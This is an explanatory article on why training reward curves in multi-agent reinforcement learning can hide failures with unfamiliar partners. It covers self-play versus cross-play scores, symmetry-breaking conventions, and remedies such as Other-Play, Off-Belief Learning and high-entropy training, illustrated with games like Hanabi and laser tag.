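# Why training-time reward curves can hide failure modes in multi-agent reinforcement learning

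## What a reward curve measures when agents learn together

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It observes its surroundings, chooses an action, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase later rewards. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, where they may cooperate, compete, or do both. Typical examples are robots sharing a warehouse, cars at a junction, and players in a card game.

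Researchers usually track training with a reward curve, which plots the agents' reward against training time. With several agents, that reward depends on which agents are playing together. An agent can reach the maximum score with the agents it trained with and still fail with others.

### Games, policies and ways of training

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. An episode is one complete play of the game, and the return is the total reward an agent or team collects in an episode, usually averaged over many episodes. An agent's co-players are the other agents in the game. They are called partners if they share the agent's interests and opponents if their interests conflict with the agent's.

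The standard mathematical model is the Markov game. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which every player sees part of the current state at each step and picks an action. The state and the players' joint action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each player receives its own reward. One player's behaviour is therefore part of every other player's environment. Leibo and colleagues point out that a policy that works against a fixed set of co-players may become useless when those co-players change.

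In a cooperative game, all players receive the same reward. In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests agree in part and conflict in part. For example, players might pick apples from patches that stop regrowing once somebody takes the last apple. Each player gains by picking, but if nobody holds back, the patches run out and all the players lose.

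Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe several ways to train agents for such games. In independent learning, each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the other agents as part of its environment. In self-play, an agent plays copies of itself or agents that learn alongside it. In population training, an agent's co-players come from a pool of policies. The main agents of AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft II, spent 35 percent of their training against their current selves and the rest against stored earlier policies. These methods can be combined freely because independent learning concerns how an agent updates its policy, while self-play and population training concern whom it plays.

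### The two quantities

According to Albrecht and colleagues, an experimenter draws a learning curve by estimating the policy's mean return at regular intervals during training, repeating the training with several random seeds, and plotting the average with an error band.

For a single agent in a fixed environment E, the height of the reward curve at time t is J(πₜ, E), the expected return of the current policy πₜ. The policy can still fail in a different environment, but every point on the curve measures performance on the same task because only the policy changes.

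When agents learn together, the co-players take the place of E, and they change too. Write μₜ for the distribution of co-players that the agent meets at time t. The curve then plots

J(πₜ, μₜ).

A rise between an early time 1 and a later time 2 has two components:

J(π₂, μ₂) − J(π₁, μ₁) = [J(π₂, μ₂) − J(π₁, μ₂)] + [J(π₁, μ₂) − J(π₁, μ₁)].

The first bracket is the agent's own improvement, measured with the later co-players. The second is the change in the old policy's return when those co-players replace the earlier ones, and it reflects no learning by the agent. In single-agent training the second bracket is zero. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes the independent learner's environment as non-stationary because its co-players change. If the experimenter freezes the co-players, the agent again faces a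 single-agent problem.

Performance in deployment is a different quantity, J(π, ν), where π is the finished policy and ν is the distribution of co-players it will meet in use. This distribution is often unknown when training ends. In an example from Leibo and colleagues, a maker of self-driving cars may not know whether its cars will be most of the traffic or a small minority among human drivers and rival systems, and the proportion may change from day to day.

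A short calculation shows how far the curve constrains deployment. Let μ be the co-player distribution at the end of training, suppose that all returns lie between a and b, and let w be the share of probability that μ and ν have in common. Then

|J(π, μ) − J(π, ν)| ≤ (1 − w)(b − a).

If the two distributions are identical, w is 1 and the last point of the curve matches the return in deployment, apart from sampling error. If no co-player appears in both, w is 0, and the inequality allows the best possible return in training alongside the worst possible return in deployment. Overlap in behaviour is what matters, because a stranger who acts as the training partners did in every situation the players reach produces the same return. In games where the co-player has almost no effect on the return, training and deployment returns agree whatever the overlap. Outside these cases, a high training curve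 does not guarantee a high return in deployment.

### Self-play and cross-play scores

The most common way to look for a difference uses agents from separate training runs. Suppose an experimenter trains S pairs of agents for a two-player game, changing only the seed. Run i yields a policy Aᵢ for the first seat and Bᵢ for the second. The experimenter plays every first-seat policy with every second-seat policy and records the returns in an S × S cross-play matrix:

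Mᵢⱼ = J(Aᵢ, Bⱼ).

Entries on the diagonal come from agents that trained together, and entries off it from agents that have never met. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the averages in the form now usual:

- self-play score: SP = (1/S) × the sum of all Mᵢᵢ
- cross-play score: XP = (1/(S(S − 1))) × the sum of all Mᵢⱼ with i ≠ j
- self-play–cross-play gap: SP − XP

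For games with more than two players, *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) takes as many joint policies as there are seats and averages the score over every way of assigning the seats to those policies. Lanctot and colleagues divide the gap between self-play and cross-play scores by the self-play score, which gives the fraction of its return that an average team loses when its members come from different runs.

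The self-play score is roughly the end point of the training curve, though the two can differ a little because agents often act with deliberate randomness while they learn. The cross-play score estimates J(π, ν) when the partners ν are agents trained by the same method from other seeds. Human partners, or agents from another laboratory, would be a different ν.

### Four drivers

Two cars approach each other on a narrow road, and each driver keeps to their own left or right. If both choose the same side, they pass and each receives a reward of 1. Otherwise they collide and each receives 0.

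A driver learning in self-play keeps left with probability p. Against a copy of itself, it earns an average reward of p for keeping left and 1 − p for keeping right. These are equal at p = 1/2, but any chance lean to one side gives that side a higher average reward, so learning strengthens the lean until the driver always keeps to that side. Meanwhile, the reward curve follows p² + (1 − p)², rising from 1/2 to 1. This formula gives the same value for p and 1 − p, so the curve doesn't show which side the driver has settled on. For example, a driver scores 0.82 whether it keeps left or right nine times in ten.

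Suppose four separate runs produce drivers that keep left, left, right and right.

| | Driver 1 (left) | Driver 2 (left) | Driver 3 (right) | Driver 4 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 (left) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver 2 (left) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver 3 (right) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Driver 4 (right) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every diagonal entry is 1, so the self-play score is 1. Four of the twelve off-diagonal entries are 1, so the cross-play score is 4/12, or 1/3, and the gap is 2/3. More careful averaging of the training curves would not have revealed this gap. All four curves end at exactly 1, so the error band across seeds has zero width there, even though most pairs of drivers from different runs collide. Matching scores across runs are therefore no evidence that the runs learned compatible behaviour.

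The figure of 1/3 is misleading. If each run settles on left or right with equal probability, two drivers from different runs agree half the time, so the expected cross-play score is 1/2. Four runs split two and two with probability 3/8, which gives a score of 1/3. They split three and one with probability 1/2, which gives the expected score of 1/2. With probability 1/8, all four choose the same side, and the experimenter sees a perfect cross-play score and no gap. With twenty runs, the lowest possible score is 180/380, about 0.47, and the chance that all twenty agree is about one in half a million.

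Real experiments have the same difficulty, and long training times make it worse. Wolski and colleagues trained eight seeds for each version of their program in Yokai, a cooperative card game, and each seed needed up to nine hours of computing. They found that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several separate values, as the zeros and ones do in the table, so a small sample can miss a cluster. In one version, three of the eight seeds were clearly weaker than the rest, and 36 of the 56 off-diagonal entries involve at least one of those three.

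The error bars also need care, because each driver appears in six of the twelve off-diagonal entries, so the entries are not independent measurements. Forkel and colleagues note that earlier papers on coordination with new partners did not estimate the standard error correctly, and they propose an estimator that uses each seed in only one pairing. This makes the error bars valid, but four runs are still too few. The score is 1 if the experimenter pairs driver 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, but 0 if the pairs are 1 with 3 and 2 with 4.

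Which side of the road to drive on is a convention, one of several equally good ways to coordinate that work only if everyone uses the same one. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, in which robots learn to avoid one another by swerving left or right, then crash half the time with robots from other training runs. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) uses traffic as one of three test environments for the same problem, in which an agent that earned high payoffs in training enters a group whose convention it does not share.

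In the driving game all the finished policies have the same self-play score, but a small game from Forkel and colleagues shows that a policy with a higher self-play score can do worse with new partners. Two players each choose one of three actions. They receive 2 if both choose the first or both choose the second, lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and receive 1 if either chooses the third. Self-play training that finds the maximum return of 2 produces a pair that always plays the first action or a pair that always plays the second. Across many runs, half the pairings between such agents earn 2 and half earn −2, so the average cross-play score is 0. Agents that always play the third action earn 1 with any partner. Somebody who chose between training methods by their reward curves would take the method that scores 2 in self-play and average 0 with new partners. Forkel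 and colleagues therefore advise researchers to measure both self-play and cross-play scores when they tune a training method for use with unfamiliar partners.

In an apple-collecting game, Lanctot and colleagues found almost no gap between agents trained together, which earned 147.34, and agents from separate runs, which earned 146.89. They presume this is because the task required no coordination.

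Agents trained in separate runs can drive well together. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) adapted a policy that imitated human drivers in Boston to simulated Singapore streets. They used self-play with a penalty for straying far from the original policy, and paired agents from five seeds at each of 19 stages of training. Success rates ranged from about 87 to 94 percent, and the self-play and cross-play averages never differed by more than 0.3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues credit the common starting policy and the penalty, which kept all the runs close to one human-like way of driving. Their maps also specify the direction of traffic, so, unlike the four drivers, the agents probably never had to choose a side of the road.

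### What the curve does establish

In a cooperative game, a reward curve that rises from the level of random play shows that the agents learned. If it then stays flat for every seed, training was stable. Its final height shows how well the agents play with each other. Albrecht and colleagues add that the curve's maximum shows whether the algorithm ever reached the desired behaviour, and that the average over training reflects its speed and stability. They consider the common reward sufficient for an informative curve in cooperative games. That is right for progress among the agents in training, but the four drivers show that the curve doesn't measure how well those agents would do with partners they didn't train with.

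In zero-sum games, agents can improve without their reward curves showing it. Albrecht and colleagues show the curves of two opponents that trained together. Both had learned to beat an untrained agent, but neither had gained an advantage over the other, so the curves did not show that either had improved. Such curves also don't measure a policy's exploitability, which is how much an opponent trained specifically against it could win beyond the value of the game.

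The gap also can't be interpreted without the self-play score. Two agents that never complete the task score 0 in both self-play and cross-play, so they show no gap. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), which groups agents by how well they play together, measures similarity as cross-play return divided by self-play return. When both returns are zero, the method treats the two agents as perfectly similar because both have failed. Cross-play return sometimes exceeds self-play return there too, as can happen when a weak agent gets a stronger partner, and the method then caps the ratio at 1. Wolski and colleagues screened out incompetent agents by setting a minimum self-play score before making any comparisons, and discarded the 11 of 22 versions of their program that fell below it.

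## Conventions shared only with training partners

The four drivers failed in cross-play because left and right are interchangeable. Swapping the two words throughout the rules would produce the same game. Such a relabelling is a symmetry of the game, meaning that it renames states, actions and observations without changing the rewards or the probabilities of what happens next.

Write φ for a relabelling and φ(π) for the policy that does under the new names what π does under the old ones. If π keeps left, φ(π) keeps right. Two agents that both follow φ(π) earn exactly what two agents that both follow π earn:

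J(φ(π), φ(π)) = J(π, π).

As with the drivers, a training run settles on π or φ(π) by chance, which researchers call symmetry breaking. The reward curve is the same either way. Agents that train together break the symmetry in the same way, but agents from separate runs may not. When an agent that learned π is paired with one that learned φ(π), their return J(π, φ(π)) may be far lower than in training.

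### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they receive its payoff. Otherwise they receive nothing. Nine levers pay 1.0 and the tenth pays 0.9. The players have no shared names for the levers, so the nine are interchangeable and only the tenth stands out.

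Agents trained together in self-play settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1.0 when both agents pull the same one, so they earn 1.0. Agents from another run also settle on one of the nine, but the chance that it is the same lever is only 1/9, so the expected score in cross-play, where agents from different runs are paired, is about 0.11. Two agents that pull the 0.9 lever earn 0.9 whether or not they trained together.

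Agents trained with Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, learn to choose the 0.9 lever. In their experiment with 30 seeds, these agents earned 0.9 both in training and with partners from other runs, while self-play agents earned 1.0 in training but failed with new partners. The training curves therefore rank the two methods in the wrong order, since self-play leads by 0.1 in training but trails by about 0.79 with an independently trained partner. Further training would not help self-play, because it maximises the team's own return and choosing the 0.9 lever never does that.

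The 0.9 lever is a good choice only if the partner reasons the same way. An agent that pulls it earns nothing with a partner trained by self-play, because that partner always pulls one of the other nine. Treutlein and colleagues note that the best response to a population of self-play agents is to pick among those nine at random. Other-Play addresses zero-shot coordination, in which the designers of two agents can agree on a training method but not on the policies it produces.

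### How Other-Play works

Self-play looks for the pair of policies π¹ and π² that maximises J(π¹, π²). Other-Play maximises

E[J(π¹, φ(π²))],

where E denotes the average over relabellings φ drawn at random, with equal probability, from the game's symmetries. The agent must do well with a partner that may have broken the symmetries differently.

In the lever game, suppose both players pull the 0.9 lever with probability q. Relabelling spreads the partner's remaining probability evenly over the other nine levers, so the objective is

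0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9.

This equals 1/9 at q = 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at q = 1.

Hu and colleagues (2020) implement Other-Play by randomly relabelling the game for each agent separately at the start of every episode. In a card game, one agent might see the red cards as blue while its partner sees them as green. The program translates each agent's actions back into the real game. The rest of the learning algorithm can stay the same, so Other-Play can work with most self-play methods.

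Other-Play requires the designer to list the game's symmetries. It also needs the game to have a choice that relabelling leaves unchanged. The driving game has no such choice, so a driver paired with a randomly relabelled partner earns 1/2 on average on either side of the road. The Other-Play training curve would stay at 1/2, which is also the correct cross-play score.

### Hanabi

Researchers often test these methods on Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point for each card it adds, for a maximum of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own.

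On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of the team's eight hint tokens to identify all the cards of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand. The team recovers a token when a player discards a card or successfully plays a 5. If a player plays a card out of order, the team loses one of its three lives, and the game ends when all three are gone.

Hints are scarce, so a team gains by giving them a second meaning. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a team that names a colour only when the card is ready to play, and so can read "green" as "play this card". Self-play produces many such codes, and they differ between runs. In the Other-Play experiments, one agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run read the same hint as "play your second card".

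Hanabi's five colours can be rearranged in 120 ways without changing the game, and Hu and colleagues (2020) used these rearrangements as the symmetries for Other-Play. Their base method was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a strong self-play algorithm for the game. They also tried an auxiliary task, in which the agent learns to predict whether each of its own cards is playable or safe to discard. They trained twelve agents for each combination of methods and tested them in two-player games.

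| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD + auxiliary task + Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores span 0.16 points, while the cross-play scores span almost 20. The method with the highest self-play score scores 4.4 points below the best method in cross-play.

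The twelve agents in each group differed in both network design and seed, which made coordination harder. Other-Play agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly, and scores fell as the networks became more complex. An earlier self-play agent averaged 20.99 with partners that differed only in seed.

Hu and colleagues used that agent as the control in a small test with people. They recruited 20 board game club members who knew Hanabi but were not experts, and had each play one game with the control and one with the best Other-Play agent. Different people played the same decks with the two agents. The average score was 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the control. Teams lost all their lives in 45 percent of games with the Other-Play agent and 85 percent with the control, but kept their points when they did, although the usual rules give them zero. Other-Play did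 better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. The test covers only one agent per method, but the control's drop from 20.99 to 9.15 suggests that success with agents from other seeds may not carry over to people.

Other-Play does not help with every base algorithm. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) trained ten agents for each of three self-play algorithms, with and without Other-Play. With it, average cross-play scores fell from 13.55 to 11.93, 7.70 to 6.11, and 14.12 to 11.35. Each drop is only about one to two standard errors, so none is convincing alone, but scores fell for all three algorithms.

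### Conventions that survive relabelling

Relabelling the colours does not change some conventions, so Other-Play cannot discourage them. For example, the worst partner among the agents trained with SAD and Other-Play treated a hint about any colour as a signal to play the fifth card.

Ranks in Hanabi are not interchangeable, because players must build each stack in order from 1 to 5. Hu and colleagues (2021) found that Other-Play agents consistently learned to use rank hints to tell a partner to play a card. These agents averaged 22.81 points with a partner that used rank hints the same way, but only 4.05 with one trained to favour colour hints.

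Treutlein and colleagues identified a more basic problem, which is that the Other-Play objective can have several best solutions that do not work together. For example, suppose the players in a two-round game with two levers happen to match in the first round and see that they did. They can match again if both repeat their choice or both switch. Renaming the levers does not turn "repeat" into "switch", so an Other-Play run can settle on either rule and succeed every time in training. After a first-round match, agents from different runs match again only if they learned the same rule.

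Adding a third lever removes the ambiguity, as Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Expected Return Symmetries*. After a match, both players repeat their choice, because switching would leave two levers to choose between. After a mismatch, both pull the lever that neither chose. If a match earns one point, their expected score is 1/3 in the first round and 1 in the second.

An Other-Play training curve can therefore also hide a gap. Muglich and colleagues show that the best return under the Other-Play objective is at least as high as the expected cross-play return of its solutions. The two are equal only if all the best solutions are relabellings of one another. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this flaw in the objective, rather than imperfect training, may explain the gap of more than 8 points for SAD with Other-Play in Hanabi.

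Treutlein and colleagues' remedy is a tie-breaking rule that every designer applies to choose among the best solutions. They prove that it is optimal when players agree on an algorithm but share no labels. However, the rule is an arbitrary convention agreed in advance, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid. They conclude that the original problem was badly posed, and propose that designers share only high-level ideas, without code, parameters or random seeds.

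### Off-Belief Learning

Off-Belief Learning prevents second meanings from arising by fixing in advance how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. At every turn, the agent chooses as if all past actions came from a given policy π₀ and all future ones will come from π₁, the policy it is learning.

If π₀ acts at random, its choice of hint reveals nothing about its intentions, so a hint that a card is green means only that the card is green. The agent still learns to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on them later.

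Hu and colleagues (2021) prove that, in games where players take turns, a given π₀ leads to a single π₁ whatever the seed. The proof assumes a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices, and the guarantee fails when players move at the same time. In a one-step game such as the driving game, the method is identical to self-play.

"Off-Belief Learning" demonstrates its method in a game where Alice sees a pet hidden from Bob, who must guess whether it is a cat or a dog. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or end the game for 1 point. In ten self-play runs, the agents learned to use the light as a code, but about half the runs used the opposite code from the rest. Pairs from different runs earned 10 points in about half the cases and lost 10 in the others. The Off-Belief agents revealed the pet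 and earned 5 points with every partner, half of what self-play agents earned in training.

In two-player Hanabi, the first level of Off-Belief Learning scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, which is about as well as agents can do without conventions. Hu and colleagues then repeated the procedure, using each level's policy to interpret past actions at the next level, so that agents could infer more from each other's choices. The fourth level scored 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play. Other-Play with the same network scored slightly higher in self-play (24.14) but about 2 points lower in cross-play (21.77).

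Hu and colleagues also tested both methods with an agent trained to imitate human players. With this partner, the fourth level averaged 16.76 and Other-Play averaged 8.55. Even the first level, which had a lower cross-play score than Other-Play, averaged 13.56. Cross-play scores among agents trained by one method are therefore a poor predictor of how well those agents will do with other kinds of partners.

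### Learning the symmetries

Muglich and colleagues tried to remove Other-Play's need for a list of symmetries. They define an expected return symmetry as a relabelling of actions and observations that turns every optimal self-play policy into another optimal one. The definition covers policies that keep some randomness, so that they visit all parts of the game. The relabelling may change the game's rules. For example, one pair of matching actions might give a reward of 1 immediately and another pair the same reward a step later. Swapping the pairs changes when the reward arrives but not the total, so agents can form incompatible conventions around them even though they are not symmetric in the usual sense.

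In the Hanabi experiment, each designer's program trained six self-play policies and searched for relabellings that preserved the policies' scores. It then used the best eleven relabellings in Other-Play. The base algorithm was independent PPO, a common form of independent learning.

| Method | Self-play score | Mean cross-play score | Median cross-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
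| With Other-Play, all 120 colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| With Other-Play, 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

The eleven learned relabellings worked much better than the complete list of colour symmetries, which suggests that many of the harmful conventions did not involve colour. The median score for ordinary training was 0.12, so at least half the pairings scored almost nothing.

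The same method was far less useful in OvercookedV2, a simulated kitchen where two cooks have different information. The average cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162.33 to 27.81. The gap shrank from about 156 to 12 points mainly because the agents became much worse with their training partners. Muglich and colleagues add that relabellings cannot express every difference between conventions, such as the difference between "repeat" and "switch" in the two-lever game, and that the results depend heavily on the policies used to find the symmetries.

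### Training with more randomness

Forkel and colleagues found a simpler remedy. Many learning algorithms include a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its choices. The bonus usually has a small weight, α, and raising it can stop agents from committing to an arbitrary convention.

A short calculation gives the effect in the driving game. Keeping left earns p on average and keeping right earns 1 − p, and training with the bonus comes to rest where

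log(p/(1 − p)) = (2p − 1)/α.

One solution is always p = 1/2. If α is below 1/2, there are two more, one favouring each side, and chance determines where a run ends. If α is above 1/2, p = 1/2 is the only solution and every run ends at the same policy.

Forkel and colleagues prove that every cooperative game in their model has such a threshold. Above it, training has only one resting point, and no symmetry of the game changes the policy there. The proof covers idealised training, with a separate entry for every situation and infinitely small, exact steps. Forkel and colleagues withdrew an extension to ordinary noisy steps after finding a mistake, though they still think the extension is true.

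High entropy leaves agents acting partly at random, which lowers their scores. Forkel and colleagues therefore make each agent always take its most probable action after training. They tested this in Hanabi with independent PPO, comparing α = 0.01 with α = 0.05 (0.08 for five players).

| Players | Self-play, low α | Cross-play, low α | Self-play, high α | Cross-play, high α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
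| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The low setting scores higher in self-play but lower in cross-play for every number of players. With four players, it leads by a quarter of a point in self-play and trails by almost 24 points in cross-play. The two-player cross-play score of 24.45 beat the previous best of 24.30.

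These figures come from only four seeds per setting, or five in the five-player game. Further evidence comes from 40 two-player agents trained with ten values of α. Agents trained with different values also cooperated almost perfectly, as long as the values were high and close together.

The remedy fails where good coordination requires agents to be nearly certain what their partner will do. In the driving game, it closes the gap by making both drivers choose at random. It also fails in the lever game, where a partner that chooses almost at random pulls each lever about one time in ten. The expected return is then about 0.10 for a 1.0 lever and 0.09 for the 0.9 lever, so above the threshold the agents slightly prefer the nine 1.0 levers. If each agent then takes its most probable action, it picks one of those nine, and the expected return is 1/9.

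Forkel and colleagues give a similar example based on the hidden pet. If showing the pet subtracts 3 from the reward, training with high entropy finds the best policy that works with any partner from another run. If it subtracts 8, showing the pet and guessing correctly still earns a net reward of 2, but Bob guesses too randomly during training to make up for the penalty, so Alice learns to end the game for a reward of 1 instead. In the card game Yokai, the gap closed only when α was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

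### Agreeing during the game

In some games, several options remain equally good once all arbitrary conventions are removed, and the players can agree on one only by reacting to each other. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) built a card game of this kind in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two agents have seven steps to point at one of five cards. Each then privately picks a card, and they score 1 if the picks match. During Other-Play training, each agent sees the cards in its own random order and colours.

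Ordinary self-play solved the game in training but fell to the chance level of 0.2 in cross-play. Other-Play stayed at chance in both self-play and cross-play, and high entropy did no better than chance in cross-play. The new method, MATE, combines Other-Play with joint attention, the human habit of following another person's gaze to a shared object. Each agent receives a map of where its partner attended one step earlier. An additional training objective rewards the agent for attending to the objects its partner will attend to next. MATE scored 0.872 in self-play and 0.823 in cross-play over 48 seeds.

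Other-Play agents in this game see only the cards and whether it is time to choose, so they can expect to do no better than chance with a partner they didn't train with. Much of MATE's advantage therefore depends on the extra channel between the agents. But the channel was not enough by itself, because cross-play performance fell back to chance without Other-Play or the additional objective.

MATE's advantage was smaller in an OvercookedV2 kitchen where only one cook knows the recipe. It averaged 132.2 in cross-play, compared with 125.3 for high entropy, 116.8 for Other-Play and 104.2 for ordinary training. The standard error for high entropy was 14.4, so its difference from MATE could easily be due to chance. Ordinary training again scored higher than MATE in self-play (167.6 vs. 143.3).

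Other-Play had scored only 47 in an earlier study of this kitchen. Benintendi and colleagues attribute the improvement to centring each view on the agent, which made it harder for agents to form conventions around positions on a map. When each view showed a fixed map of the kitchen, the agents formed such conventions, and relabelling the ingredients did not remove them. MATE needs a program that identifies the relevant objects during training, and Benintendi and colleagues tested it only with artificial partners.

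## Behaviour fitted to the partners met in training

When conventions clash, each agent acts sensibly according to its own convention. But agents can also fail with a new partner in a game that has only one sensible solution, because the partner leads them into situations they never encountered in training.

Agents that learn together fit their behaviour to each other's habits, which is called co-adaptation. If two cooks share a kitchen and one always leaves clean plates at the left end of the counter, the other learns to collect them there. As the cooks become more predictable, they stop meeting many situations that the kitchen allows, such as a plate in the middle of the counter or a partner blocking the way to the stove. The range of situations an agent meets during training is called its state coverage. Agents meet a wide range of situations early in training, when they act almost at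 random, but later they repeat one efficient routine.

Training cannot correct behaviour in a situation that never arises. If the team never reaches a state s with the training partners, changing the agent's action in s does not change J(π, μ). The reward curve is therefore the same whether the agent would act well in s or push against a wall until the episode ends. Its action in s is a by-product of what it learned in other states.

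Unfamiliar states can ruin a long episode even when they are rare. If a new partner leads the team into one on 1 percent of steps, and the agent gets permanently stuck half the time, the chance of completing 400 steps without getting stuck is (1 − 0.005)⁴⁰⁰, or about 13 percent.

More practice can fix poor coverage but not a pure clash of conventions. A cook who freezes at a misplaced plate should pick it up whoever the partner is, so practice with misplaced plates solves the problem. But a driver cannot learn through practice which side of the road a stranger has chosen. The two problems often occur together, since a partner with different conventions tends to lead an agent into unfamiliar states.

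### Joint-policy correlation

Lanctot and colleagues use the term joint-policy correlation for the extent to which agents' scores depend on having trained together. Their measure is the gap as a fraction of the self-play score. With D for the self-play score and O for the cross-play score, the proportional loss is

R = (D − O)/D.

Lanctot and colleagues' main test was laser tag, in which two players move around a map and fire beams. A player who hits the other twice scores a point and sends the other back to a starting position. Each player sees only part of the map, which matters more on larger maps. They also used the apple-collecting game and a pathfinding game in which both players score when both reach their destinations.

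The study compared independent learners with agents trained against mixtures of policies. The second method trains agents in levels. Level 0 acts at random, and each higher level learns a best response to a mixture of policies from its own level and those below. A best response is the policy that earns the most reward against a given set of co-players. Every policy in the mixture keeps at least a small chance of being selected, so the learner continues to meet weak and outdated opponents.

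| Game | Independent, D | Independent, O | Loss | Mixture, D | Mixture, O | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |
| Apple collecting | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
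| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | below 0 |

The published figures for the middle map are inconsistent. The reported losses are 62.5 and 8.2 percent, but the reported averages imply losses of 60.7 and 13.1 percent. The improvement is large either way.

The mixture agents in the table have ten levels. On the largest map, agents with five levels did almost as well, with a loss of 15.6 percent, while agents with three levels had a loss of 24.6 percent.

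On the smallest and largest maps, independent learners score higher than mixture-trained agents when playing with the agents they trained with, but lower with strangers. Choosing the training method by the scores of agents trained together would therefore lose 6.6 points per episode with strangers on the smallest map and 10.2 on the largest. But in the two games where independent learners scored almost the same with familiar and unfamiliar co-players, mixture training lowered scores with both, by about 5 percent in apple collecting and 14 to 17 percent in pathfinding.

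Each entry in these matrices is the sum of both players' rewards, averaged over 100 episodes. In laser tag, this sum counts the points the players score against each other. On the largest map, it falls from 20.15 for players from the same run to 5.71 for players from different runs. The average loss per policy is still correct, because the game is symmetric and the matrix covers both seats. But a single entry doesn't show whether both players scored less or one dominated the other. Lanctot and colleagues describe a general version with separate figures for each player.

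The experiment cannot separate the effect of the conventions agents settle on from the effect of the situations they practise. A new seed changes both, because an agent with a different routine practises different situations. A larger map allows more routines, but it also has more places that a given pair never visits. Training against a mixture of partners could help with both problems.

### One landmark left

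*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) reports a test that comes closer to isolating poor coverage. Three agents move around a flat area with three landmarks, and the team does best when each agent occupies a different landmark and none collide. Every agent sees the positions of the landmarks and the other agents. The researchers trained the agents with MADDPG, an algorithm that uses information about all the agents during training but lets each act on its own observations afterwards.

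Each agent learned to favour a particular landmark. In one run, the team covered all three landmarks in 48 percent of episodes, and agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99 percent of those episodes. Agents 1 and 2 shared the other two landmarks, each taking its favourite about three-quarters of the time.

Matiisen and colleagues then paired each trained agent with two scripted partners that always went straight to fixed landmarks. This left one landmark for the trained agent to cover. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the team covered all three landmarks.

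| | Landmark 1 free | Landmark 2 free | Landmark 3 free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 65 | 42 | 3 |
| Agent 2 | 28 | 75 | 2 |
| Agent 3 | 5 | 2 | 78 |

The trained agents succeeded more often than the original team when their favourite landmark was free, but almost always failed when the free landmark was one they had avoided in training. The favourites began as a convention among the three agents. Agent 3 had hardly ever needed another landmark, because its training partners always left landmark 3 free. The failures are not a clash of conventions, because the scripted partners' destinations were plain to see, so there was nothing to agree on. Four of the nine combinations succeed at most one time in twenty, but the average across all nine is 33 percent, which looks like a moderate decline from 48 percent.

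The same pattern appeared in all five training runs. Matiisen and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Ensembles.** Each position had several policies, so that agents met more varied partners. Success with trained partners rose, but the gap remained. Perhaps all the policies for a position had learned the same favourite landmark.
- **A shared network.** All three agents used the same policy. They did much worse with each other than the original agents, but better with scripted partners.
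- **Shuffling.** The program changed the order of the agents at the start of each episode. An agent could no longer assume that the partner in a given position would take a given landmark. Success rates were then similar with trained and scripted partners.

A comparison of training scores would have favoured the ensemble, which left the problem in place, and rejected the shared network, which reduced it.

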